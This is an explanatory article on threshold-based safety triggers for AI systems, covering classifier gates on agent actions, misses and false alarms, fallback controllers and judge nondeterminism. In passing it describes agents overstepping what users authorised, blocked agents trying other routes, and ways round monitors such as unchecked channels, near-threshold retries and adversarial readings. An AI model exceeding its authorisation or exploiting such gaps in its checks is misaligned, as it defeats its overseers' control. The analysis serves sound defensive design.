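# Deterministic safety triggers in AI systems: threshold crossings, calibration and measurement error

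## The parts of a threshold trigger

A threshold trigger is a rule that starts a predefined safety intervention when a measured value reaches a fixed limit. The cut-out in an electric kettle works this way, and so does software that holds back an AI assistant's email when a classifier rates the text as too risky. Engineers call such a trigger deterministic when the same reading always produces the same response. They can test the comparison, log it and prove things about it, but the measurement that feeds it is usually much harder to verify.

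AI systems and their developers use threshold triggers in several places. An output classifier scores a model's text, and the system withholds the text if the score is too high. A gate checks an AI agent's proposed action, such as a payment or a shell command, and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. In a robot or a vehicle, a monitor can switch control from a learned program to a simpler, trusted fallback. With a capability threshold, a developer commits to stronger safeguards once tests of a model reach a stated level.

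### From hazard to intervention

All of these share one chain:

hazard *h* → measurement → score *s* → comparison with the threshold *θ* → intervention → resulting state

The hazard is the true quantity or fact that matters for safety, and a monitor can rarely observe it. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for tracking the risk of AI systems after deployment, defines risk as expected harm, R = E[L(ω)]. Here ω is one possible outcome of the system's interactions with the world, and L(ω) is the size of the harm in that outcome. Its monitor cannot directly observe R, L or the outcome probabilities, so it has to infer the state of the risk from the interactions it can record.

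Measurement turns whatever the monitor can record into a score s, and a higher score means more danger. The trigger fires when s ≥ θ, so a score equal to the threshold θ counts as a crossing. Firing starts the intervention, which might block an action, stop an output or hand control to a fallback or a person. The last item in the chain is the resulting state, which is the condition of the world after the intervention ends and the only item that matters to a potential victim.

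The chain is older than AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the protective systems of chemical plants in much the same way: sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition, and "final elements" such as valves then bring the plant to a safe state.

### An assistant that sends email and moves money

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of gates on AI agents, uses the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money for its user. The assistant must follow three policies. It must never email private personal data to a recipient outside an approved list. Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap within a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

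Checking the cap takes only arithmetic. Suppose the cap is $500, the assistant has already sent a recipient $480 today, and it now proposes to send $30 more. The score is the resulting total, $510. The policy permits totals up to and including $500, so the threshold is $500.01 and the trigger fires. The gate blocks the transfer, the running total stays at $480, and a transfer of $20 later in the day would still go through. Revocation is even simpler, because the score is a single bit that flips when the user withdraws access.

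A lookup can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but not whether the body of an email contains private data. A nine-digit number may be a social security number or an order number. A sentence about the neighbour in the corner flat who has started chemotherapy reveals private medical information without including a name or number. The gate therefore needs a judge, a model or classifier that reads the email and returns a score, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

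The cap is an exact trigger because its score is the quantity the policy limits, and the gate computes that quantity without error from its own records. The check for private data is a scored trigger because its score only estimates the fact the policy refers to. Both make the same deterministic comparison. Exact triggers still have dependencies. Ray's cap needs a trusted clock to determine which day a transfer belongs to, and a correct total doesn't show whether the recipient is a fraudster, so a $400 payment to a thief would pass.

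### Misses, false alarms and the ROC curve

A scored trigger can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a dangerous case in which it stays silent, and a false alarm is a safe case in which it fires. Take 1,000 emails to recipients outside the approved list, 50 of which contain private data, and a judge that scores each from 0 to 1. With θ at 0.5, invented but plausible counts might look like this:

| | Trigger fires (s ≥ 0.5) | Trigger stays silent (s < 0.5) |
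|---|---|---|
| Private data (50 emails) | 45 correct blocks | 5 misses |
| No private data (950 emails) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct passes |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the gate lets through, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the gate blocks, here 95 out of 950, also 10%. In symbols, the miss rate is β(θ) = P(s < θ | dangerous) and the false-alarm rate is α(θ) = P(s ≥ θ | safe).

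Raising the threshold θ without changing the judge can only turn blocks into passes, so false alarms fall or stay the same, and misses rise or stay the same. Lowering θ does the reverse.

| Threshold θ | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 380 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 95 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 19 | 30% | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers devised during the Second World War, plots the hit rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for every possible θ. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* explains that the lowest possible threshold always fires and the highest never does, so the curve has the same two ends for every judge. An email filter set to the lowest threshold blocks everything, which makes both rates one, and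 at the highest it blocks nothing, which makes both zero. Between those ends, a good judge's curve bows towards the corner where the hit rate is one and the false-alarm rate is zero, while a coin-flipping judge's curve is the straight diagonal.

Choosing θ selects a point on the curve without changing the curve. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for any fixed body of information about a proposed action, there is a best attainable frontier. No rule or committee of judges working from that same information can have fewer false alarms than the frontier at the same miss rate. If a judge uses the information poorly, a better one can get closer to the frontier, but moving the frontier requires new information.

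Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ray ran 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant, and found areas between 0.66 and 0.86. These values are middling, and the instructions lacked the context that a working gate would have. Two curves can enclose the same area but differ widely at the point where the gate operates, so a developer can't predict performance in service from the area alone, even if it is measured precisely. A useful specification limits both error rates, for example to at most 5% misses and at most 10% false alarms.

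Error rates also don't show how often the people who handle the alarms will face a false one. At θ = 0.5 the invented judge raises 140 alarms, and 45 of them are real, about one in three. If only 5 emails in 1,000 contained private data, the same judge at the same threshold would raise about 104 alarms, of which four or five would be real. The share of real alarms falls, even though both error rates stay the same, because the dangerous cases are rarer, as serious ones tend to be.

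### A gate in daily use

The same trade-off arises in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs real commands. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that replaces much of this approval. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, pass without a check, and the rest go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second stage reconsiders only the actions the first flagged, using written reasoning. The gate has no numerical θ. A "yes" is in effect a score of 1 against a threshold of 1, and the developers adjust the gate's caution by rewording the instruction.

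Because the second stage can lift blocks but never add them, it has the same effect as raising a threshold. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone gave 8.5% false alarms (roughly 850 needless blocks) and 6.6% misses. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% (about 40 blocks) but raised misses to 17%. The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

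In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation, such as a forced overwrite of shared code, but wrongly treated a vague request like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent to it. The hazard here is a mismatch between an action and what a person meant to authorise, which no instrument measures directly.

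Auto mode also contains an exact trigger. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the human user. The count is exact, but an exact trigger that takes its input from a scored one, here the classifier, inherits its misses. If the classifier misses ten dangerous actions in a session and blocks nothing, the counter stays at zero.

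Whether a miss rate is tolerable depends on what the gate replaces. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the gate blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not guarding their own code, but the gap is so wide that carelessness does not obviously explain all of it. The gate's 11% miss rate here does not show an improvement on the earlier 17% miss rate, because a planted, plainly dangerous command is easier to catch than an agent's well-meant overreach.

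### What the idea takes from industrial safety

Process engineers have built threshold triggers into plants for decades and distinguish two kinds, trips and interlocks. According to HSE's *Control systems*, a trip detects that a plant has gone beyond a set point and acts to restore a safe state, whereas an interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. In an AI system, a switch to a fallback controller is a trip, and a gate on an agent's tool calls is an interlock. HSE adds that a trip should not reset itself without good justification, while an interlock resets itself by nature. For example, the gate on the $500 cap blocks one transfer and then checks the next one separately.

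The best-known trip is the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The safety report of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, *PBAPS UFSAR* (2019), describes a protection system that shuts the reactor down if monitored variables exceed established limits. US law distinguishes the setting of such a device from the safety limit. Under eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, the federal rule on reactor licences, a safety limit is a bound on a physical variable that protects the barriers against a release of radioactivity. The operator must choose the device's setting so that the protective action corrects the situation before the variable exceeds that limit. The setting corresponds to θ. An AI developer who puts θ exactly at the level where harm begins leaves no room for a slow response or a bad reading.

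According to HSE, the factors that determine how well a protective system performs include the accuracy of its instruments, its speed of response, adequate margins and its independence from the system it protects. All of these apply to AI, but the instruments themselves correspond less closely. A pressure gauge responds to the pressure itself, and a laboratory can check it against a reference, whereas a judge of private data responds to wording, and the only reference is what people decide to call private.

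Threshold triggers in AI are usually called "guardrails", a term that obscures their dependence on measurement. A road guardrail has no threshold to set and blocks a car without having to detect it, but a threshold trigger does nothing about a danger that its score fails to register. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI guardrails, discusses whether the concept is over-simplistic and points to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk.

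Even when a trigger detects a problem correctly, the intervention that follows can fail or lead to harm. *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers events at the Salem plant in which the reactor's automatic shutdown failed, and warns that such a failure could rupture the cooling system. With AI agents, the intervention can work as designed and the run can still end in harm, because a blocked agent tries something else. Ray ran an agent through 389 tasks containing planted attacks, once without a gate and once with one. In 34 tasks, the attack succeeded only without the gate. In 5, it succeeded only with the gate, after the run took a different course. Overall, the gate still did far more good than harm.

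A log entry showing that s reached the threshold θ records one event in the middle of the chain. The crossing implies that the harm was prevented only if the other links in the chain also held.

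## What a deterministic trigger guarantees

People who call a safety trigger deterministic may be making any of five claims. The table gives each a short name and shows how it could fail for the assistant that sends email and moves money.

| Claim | Meaning | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable decision | The same score always leads to the same decision | None, as long as θ stays fixed |
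| Repeatable score | The same input always gets the same score | The judge gives one email 0.51 on Monday and 0.49 on Tuesday |
| Full coverage | Every relevant action passes through the trigger | The assistant posts the text through a web form that the gate doesn't check |
| Execution | Whenever the trigger fires, the intervention takes place | The mail program stops waiting for the gate's answer and sends the email |
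| Prevention | The intervention prevents the harm | The gate blocks an email after an earlier one has already revealed the diagnosis |

The threshold rule, "fire when s ≥ θ", guarantees only that, for a fixed θ, the same score always gets the same decision. It doesn't specify where s comes from, which actions are scored, or what happens after the decision. If θ is above 0, a judge that scores every email 0 would produce repeatable scores and decisions but never block anything.

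Developers have to establish the other claims separately. Two bodies of theory help by adding assumptions to the threshold rule. One covers gates that can block an action outright, and the other covers machines that need a second controller to take over.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray works out which policies a gate could enforce if its information were always correct. A policy here is a set of acceptable sequences of actions, which may be infinitely long. The gate's inputs are the actions that have already gone through and the action the agent proposes next. It must decide before the proposed action takes effect, because nobody can undo it.

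For enforcement, Ray requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters the actions of an agent that complies with the policy throughout. Both properties are needed because a useless gate could be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

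The theorem also depends on a technical meaning of "safety". A policy is a safety policy if every violation happens at a definite point and no later action can repair it. A spending cap is a safety policy because the violation occurs with the transfer that takes the total over the cap. A history is good if no violation has occurred in it yet.

To tell good histories from bad ones, the gate needs memory. Ray gives it a finite set of internal states, a few stored values, and counters, such as one running total for each recipient and day. The theorem then says that a deterministic gate of this kind can enforce a policy exactly when two conditions hold: the policy is a safety policy, and the gate's memory is rich enough to recognise the good histories. (The policy must also allow at least one sequence.)

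Suppose the daily cap is $1,000 per recipient and the assistant has already sent a recipient $900 today. If it proposes to send $150 more, the gate blocks the transfer because the total would be $1,050 and the history would no longer be good. The counter stays at $900.

The proof that the two conditions are sufficient generalises this example. The gate uses its memory of the allowed actions to check whether each proposed action would keep the history good. If so, it allows the action and updates its memory, and if not, it blocks the action and leaves its memory unchanged. The history starts out good and every allowed action keeps it good, so the gate is sound. An agent that complies throughout never proposes an action that would make the history bad, so the gate is also transparent.

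The proof that the conditions are necessary is by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety policy. Then some endless sequence of actions, x, breaks the policy even though, after any finite number of steps, some continuation would still satisfy it. An agent now proposes the actions of x one at a time. At each step, a fully compliant agent could have produced the same history and proposed the same next action, and transparency requires the gate to allow the compliant agent's action. Because the gate is deterministic, it makes the same decision for the same history and proposal, so it also allows the next action of x. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts its soundness.

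The remaining condition is on memory. A gate that enforces a policy can also be used to recognise good histories. A finite history is good exactly when the gate allows every step, because transparency makes the gate allow all of a good history and soundness makes it block some step of a bad one.

No such gate can enforce the policy "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." An assistant that makes a payment and then sends emails forever breaks the policy, but a confirmation could still arrive after any number of emails. The gate has to allow or block the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come, while blocking it may stop an assistant that was about to confirm. Choosing at random doesn't help either, as Ray shows with a version of the same proof. A system that can hold the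 payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives can enforce the policy, but then the payment no longer takes effect at once.

Setting a limit on the wait makes the policy enforceable but doesn't guarantee a confirmation. If the policy allows at most three other actions between a payment and its confirmation, the gate can count them and then block everything except a confirmation. If the assistant never confirms, it can do nothing more, so the policy holds even though the payment stays unconfirmed.

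The theorem therefore proves that a policy holds, assuming full coverage and execution, and this guarantee is only as good as the policy. Coverage fails if the assistant can also reach the user's bank through a web browser, because the counter then stays at 900 while the real total rises. Ray also assumes that a block has no effects of its own, which leaves out delays and the agent's later attempts, and that the gate receives correct answers to every factual question the policy raises. The check on private data has only a fallible judge, so a developer can at most bound its error rate through calibration.

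### Handing control to a trusted fallback

A gate can safely block a transfer because doing so leaves things no worse than before. Blocking a steering command isn't safe when a delivery robot is rolling towards a wall, because the robot keeps rolling.

Control engineers deal with this through the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. An untrusted controller, often a learned program, runs the machine in normal operation, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback controller when a switching condition holds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces the design to Seto, Sha and their colleagues and notes that engineers have developed it extensively for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. The paper itself covers learned control of mobile phone networks, where the control loop takes between 10 milliseconds and a second, which is too short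 to ask a program to explain its decisions. Simplex is appealing because engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching condition, both of which are small and deterministic, and not the learned program.

The safety argument uses three nested regions. The outermost is the safe region, which the machine must never leave. The recoverable region lies inside it, and from there the fallback can keep the machine safe. The normal region lies inside the recoverable region, and the monitor does not override the learned controller there.

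Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and that its fallback brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From top speed it needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop, so at that speed the recoverable region begins 1 metre from the wall. If detecting the danger and switching controllers takes up to half a second, the robot can travel another metre in that time. The monitor must therefore fire when the robot is 2 metres from the wall. The argument then goes step by step:

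1. The robot starts more than 2 metres from the wall, in the normal region. This is an assumption about how people deploy it.
2. When the distance falls to 2 metres, the monitor fires. This assumes that the monitor reads the true distance.
3. During the switch the robot covers at most 1 metre, whatever the learned controller commands. This assumes firm limits on both the robot's speed and the delay.
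4. The fallback takes over with at least 1 metre to spare. This assumes that the switch works and that the learned controller has no other route to the motors.
5. The fallback stops the robot before the wall. This assumes that its proof fits the real robot, including its brakes and the floor under it.
6. The learned controller gets control back only when the robot is again more than 2 metres away, and the argument starts over. This assumes a rule for handing control back, and a fallback that can reverse the robot out of danger.

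The robot is always in one of these stages, and in each of them it is within the safe region. The argument doesn't depend on how good the learned controller is, so it holds even if that controller drives straight at the wall.

The guarantee depends on the listed assumptions, and the one about measurement deserves the most suspicion. According to Al-Eryani, every statement of the guarantee that he knows of assumes either that the monitor measures the true state or that its errors are random and have known limits. The argument for the guarantee also fails if the switch is late or an adversary controls the readings. However, the monitor only has to determine which side of the boundary the machine is on, which may take fewer sensors than measuring its full state.

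Simplex is harder to apply to an agent that works with software. Braking distance can be calculated from physics, but there is no comparable formula for an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database. Stopping it there might leave some records in both places and others in neither. To get the Simplex guarantee, a developer has to define the states from which a fallback can recover, and then build a fallback that recovers from them.

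### Why the same input can get two scores

Both arguments assume that the trigger works from correct facts. A language model acting as the judge may not even be consistent, and might give the same email a different score the second time.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and normally picks among them at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the token with the highest score and the text should therefore be the same every time.

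*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, when a computer adds 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, the total is 0.1 if it adds the two huge numbers first, because they cancel. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, rounding removes the 0.1 and the total is 0.

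The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums changes with the size of the batch. Repeating a calculation with the same batch gives the same result. The lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and got bit-for-bit identical answers. But users don't control how many other requests the server receives, so for them the result varies unpredictably.

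To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different completions. After it replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the choice when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores. A judge that answers "yes" or "no" therefore has a hidden threshold where the two words' scores are equal. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one changed word early on can change the rest of the text, so the verdict may change even when the two answers weren't nearly tied at the start.

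Several teams have measured how often judges change their verdicts at temperature zero:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put 29 questions to two small OpenAI models repeatedly. Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, the second model's rate was 50%.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times over. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other 10, about a third of repeat verdicts disagreed.
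- *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a judge that returns a number, as a threshold trigger needs. Over five runs on each of 30 responses, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature zero and 1.01 at temperature one.

These judges were rating chatbot answers, so their rates don't carry over directly to a gate on private data. The evidence on safety behaviour itself points the same way but is less direct. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse harmful requests, found that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text across repeated runs for only 17.6% of prompts at temperature zero. Differently worded refusals are still refusals, so its decision may have changed on far fewer than the other 82.4% of prompts.

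Averages can hide this instability. The judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* picked the same overall winner in all ten runs because its changed verdicts roughly cancelled out. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeated every set-up of a GPT-4.1 judge on 500 prompts and also found that similar totals could hide substantial changes in individual verdicts. When she changed the judge's instructions to prioritise accuracy, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns, but the total score barely moved. This matters for gates like the one in Claude Code, whose developers adjust its caution by rewording an instruction, because a stable miss rate doesn't show that the gate still misses the same actions.

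The danger with a threshold trigger is greatest for inputs that score near θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 and an email with private data scores 0.51 on average, with repeated scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gate blocks the email about 84% of the time and lets it through about 16%. If the assistant tries to send the same email three times and the errors are independent, at least one copy gets through with probability 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. An email with an average score of 0.8 is 30 standard deviations above θ and would practically never get through.

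Developers can make scores repeatable by accepting slower processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang that uses the Thinking Machines routines. It reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' own version. A gate could also store its verdict on each email and reuse it for exact copies, but a copy with even one changed comma would count as a new email. Neither method makes the judge more accurate. If a judge with repeatable scores wrongly gives an email 0.49, it will let that email through every time.

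### Replacing the judge with rules

A developer doesn't need a judge when a policy depends only on facts in a database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on a simulated airline help desk from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, but the tools don't enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the policy says the customer can't cancel it. The tool reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing is wrong. The team found that 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, were silent in this way.

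The team wrote four gates as short programs that read the booking database before a change takes effect. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, another checks baggage charges, and a third blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a change, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

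The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without them (29.6%) and in 105 of 250 with them (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same result, 30.8% without the gates and 43.1% with them. The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate fired at least once, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

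The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking rather than relying on the customer's account. Gated agents solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, while ungated agents solved it in at most 1 of 16.

The gates were equally deterministic but differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted each rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the rejected change.

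| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate ran exactly as programmed and was wrong 40 times out of 42. Ray's theorem assumes a correct policy, and this gate shows how easily a programmer can encode an incorrect one. When the team removed the gates one at a time from a set that also included a fifth candidate, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the agent's success.

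Execution and prevention also had gaps. If a gate's own program crashes, the system lets the change through, a choice the team made to avoid blocking legitimate work. In one task, the gate blocked a forbidden change each time the agent tried it, but all five runs still failed to give the customer the right result.

The experiment supports rule-based gates only for systems whose tools permit actions the policy forbids. In a simulated shop whose tools already check their own rules, similar gates didn't help, and successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, partly because of a programming error in a gate. The team used the same 50 tasks to write and test the airline gates, so the result doesn't show how well the gates would work on new tasks. Some of the gain may come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what it did wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes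 and improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the team ran that test only once, and the confidence interval for the improvement starts just above zero.

### NEXUS and the threshold that changed little

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a scored threshold to check an agent's plan before any tool runs. It tests the plan against nine fixed rules, which cover problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending, and grades each violation by severity. It also searches the plan for passwords and sensitive file names. A small statistical model gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1.

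The rules take precedence over the score. NEXUS always blocks a plan with two or more critical violations. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is 0.75 or above and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. For less severe violations, it asks for confirmation or a revised plan. If it finds no violations, it asks for confirmation when the score is at least 0.70 and otherwise lets the plan run.

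Hossain and colleagues varied both thresholds over a grid and found that NEXUS caught the same share of unsafe plans, 94.2%, at every setting. They say this is because the rules and the search for sensitive content fire on every unsafe plan, whatever the score. But in the main test NEXUS allowed six of 103 unsafe plans, along with 24 of 25 safe ones, so the checks didn't fire on every unsafe plan. Moving the thresholds didn't help catch the ones that the rules had missed.

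The result also depends on counting a request for confirmation as a catch, just like a block. Under that definition, the 0.75 threshold couldn't change the catch rate. But adding the score to the rules did turn 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, and a block was the right answer in all 35 cases. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what users do when asked. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If users treated these 35 plans the same way, about 30 would go ahead, so the threshold could matter a great deal for safety in use even though it looks irrelevant in the NEXUS figures.

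The main test set doesn't establish how NEXUS would perform in service. The team generated nearly all of the test plans from nine templates and trained the risk score on plans from the same templates. It also added three of the nine rules during development. Few plans fell in the middle range of risk, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold would matter if there were more of them. The set had only 25 safe plans, so one false alarm is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from near zero to about 20%.

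Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The team reports an F1 score (a single figure that combines catches, misses and false alarms) of 0.949, but the counts above give 0.965. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, but the benchmark contains 428 plans. Either some plans appear in more than one set, which would make the test easier, or a stated size is wrong.

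NEXUS did worse on 200 plans that the team wrote without using the rules' vocabulary. According to the table of outcomes, it let through 23 of 165 unsafe plans (14%) and stopped 16 of 35 safe ones. The miss rate is uncertain because other figures for the same test imply 6% and 21%.

Two further tests show what information the rules need. In the first, the danger built up over several steps. For example, an agent might read a sensitive file, summarise it, and then send the summary to an outside address, without any single step breaking a rule. NEXUS caught none of 95 such cases when it checked each step alone, and all 95 when it had a memory of earlier steps. This illustrates the memory condition of Ray's theorem, although the team wrote the cases and knew what the memory had to hold.

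The second test used AgentHarm, a public benchmark of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones, many of which call for the same tools. NEXUS saw the tools but not the user's request, so more memory would not have helped. It flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and, by the reported figures, about 68% of the harmless ones.

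## Why the threshold function must be monotone

A relation is monotone if it never reverses direction. Threshold triggers involve three monotone relations that people often run together:

- The response never weakens as the score rises.
- The score never falls as the hazard rises.
- The miss rate never falls as the threshold θ rises.

Each of the three monotone relations supports a different guarantee. If the response never weakens as the score rises, a worse reading can't lead to a milder intervention. If the score never falls as the hazard rises, a trigger that fires at one level of danger also fires at every higher level. If the miss rate never falls as θ rises, a developer can calibrate the threshold with a simple search. Only the relation between hazard and score connects the trigger to the danger, and it is the hardest to establish.

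### A higher score never gets a weaker response

A trigger with one threshold and one intervention always satisfies this relation, so the requirement matters only when the response has several levels. CENTRY, the monitoring proposal by Banerjee and Raju, gives each of three parts of an AI system (its datasets, hardware and models) a risk rating ρ between 0 and 1. A policy then maps each rating to an intervention.

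Theorem 4 of CENTRY assumes that the available interventions are ordered from weakest to strongest. It also assumes that such a policy divides the scale from 0 to 1 into successive intervals and never assigns a weaker intervention to a higher interval. Under these assumptions, if ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂, the intervention at ρ₂ is at least as strong as the one at ρ₁.

Because ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂, the interval that contains ρ₂ is either the one that contains ρ₁ or a later one. Later intervals never have weaker interventions, so the intervention at ρ₂ is at least as strong as the one at ρ₁.

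The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the policy, and it does not guarantee that the rating is right. A monitor that rated every system 0.1 would satisfy it. Banerjee and Raju bound the true risk in a separate theorem, which requires a limit on how often the rating is too low. The first theorem still gives a useful design rule, because a programmer can enforce it in a table of intervals and check it by reading the table.

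A policy learned from experience need not be monotone, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. CENTRY trains its policy to minimise a total that includes the predicted excess of each rating over its allowed level and a penalty for intervening. Suppose, with invented figures, that the allowed level is 0.3 and the penalty for a strong intervention is 0.2. At a rating of 0.6, intervening would bring the rating down to 0.3, so the total is 0.2 with the intervention and 0.3 without it. At a rating of 0.95, intervening would bring the rating down only to 0.85, so the total is 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75 with the intervention and 0.65 without it. The policy with the lowest total therefore intervenes at 0.6 but not at 0.95.

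A developer who wants to ensure that a higher rating never gets a weaker response has to build that order into the policy. Even then, the theorem covers only a fixed policy. If CENTRY updates its intervals overnight, a rating of 0.7 tomorrow may get a weaker response than 0.6 got today. Nobody knows how often a learned policy would respond less strongly to a higher rating in practice, because Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally.

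### A greater hazard never gets a lower score

Suppose that the score depends only on the hazard, s = f(h), and that f is continuous and strictly increasing. For any θ within the range of the score, exactly one hazard level gets the score θ, and that level is f⁻¹(θ). Greater hazards score higher than θ and smaller ones score lower. Therefore

s ≥ θ exactly when h ≥ f⁻¹(θ).

A threshold on the score is then a threshold on the hazard. For example, let h be the number of customer records in an email attachment, and let s = h/(h + 10). The trigger fires at 10 or more records if θ is 0.5, and at 40 or more if θ is 0.8. A developer who knows f can decide how many records are too many and then calculate θ. One who knows only that f increases can be sure that a cut-off exists, but not where it is. θ must also lie within the score's range. If the score levelled off at 0.7, a trigger with θ at 0.75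 would never fire, however many records the attachment held.

The equivalence fails when f changes direction. Let the hazard h run from 0 to 2, with s = f(h) = h(2 − h) and θ = 0.75. The trigger fires when h(2 − h) ≥ 0.75, which rearranges to (h − 0.5)(h − 1.5) ≤ 0, so it fires only for h from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Hazard h | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
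| Trigger | silent | fires | fires | fires | silent |

At h = 1.8 the trigger does not fire, even though the danger is greater than at any hazard that sets it off. Lowering θ to 0.36 would catch this case, but the trigger would also fire for a hazard of only 0.2. The two hazards have the same score, so no rule that uses only this score can separate them, and the developer needs another measurement.

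Testing can easily miss the problem. If all the test cases have hazards between 0 and 1, and the turning point is just above 1, the score rises with the hazard in every test. Developers often have few examples of severe harm, so the untested part of the range tends to be the dangerous end.

### Raising the threshold never removes a miss

As the email judge's error rates showed, raising θ can add misses but can't remove any. This is why calibration can be simple: a developer looks for the highest θ with an acceptable miss rate, and every lower θ is then acceptable as well. (Calibration needs other methods when the loss is not monotone.)

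This relation holds for any score, even one drawn at random, so it is not evidence that the score tracks the hazard. Suppose again that s = h(2 − h), that every case with h of at least 1 is dangerous, and that the dangerous cases are spread evenly between h = 1 and h = 2.

| Threshold θ | Miss rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 20% | h above 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 50% | h above 1.5 |
| 0.96 | 80% | h above 1.2 |
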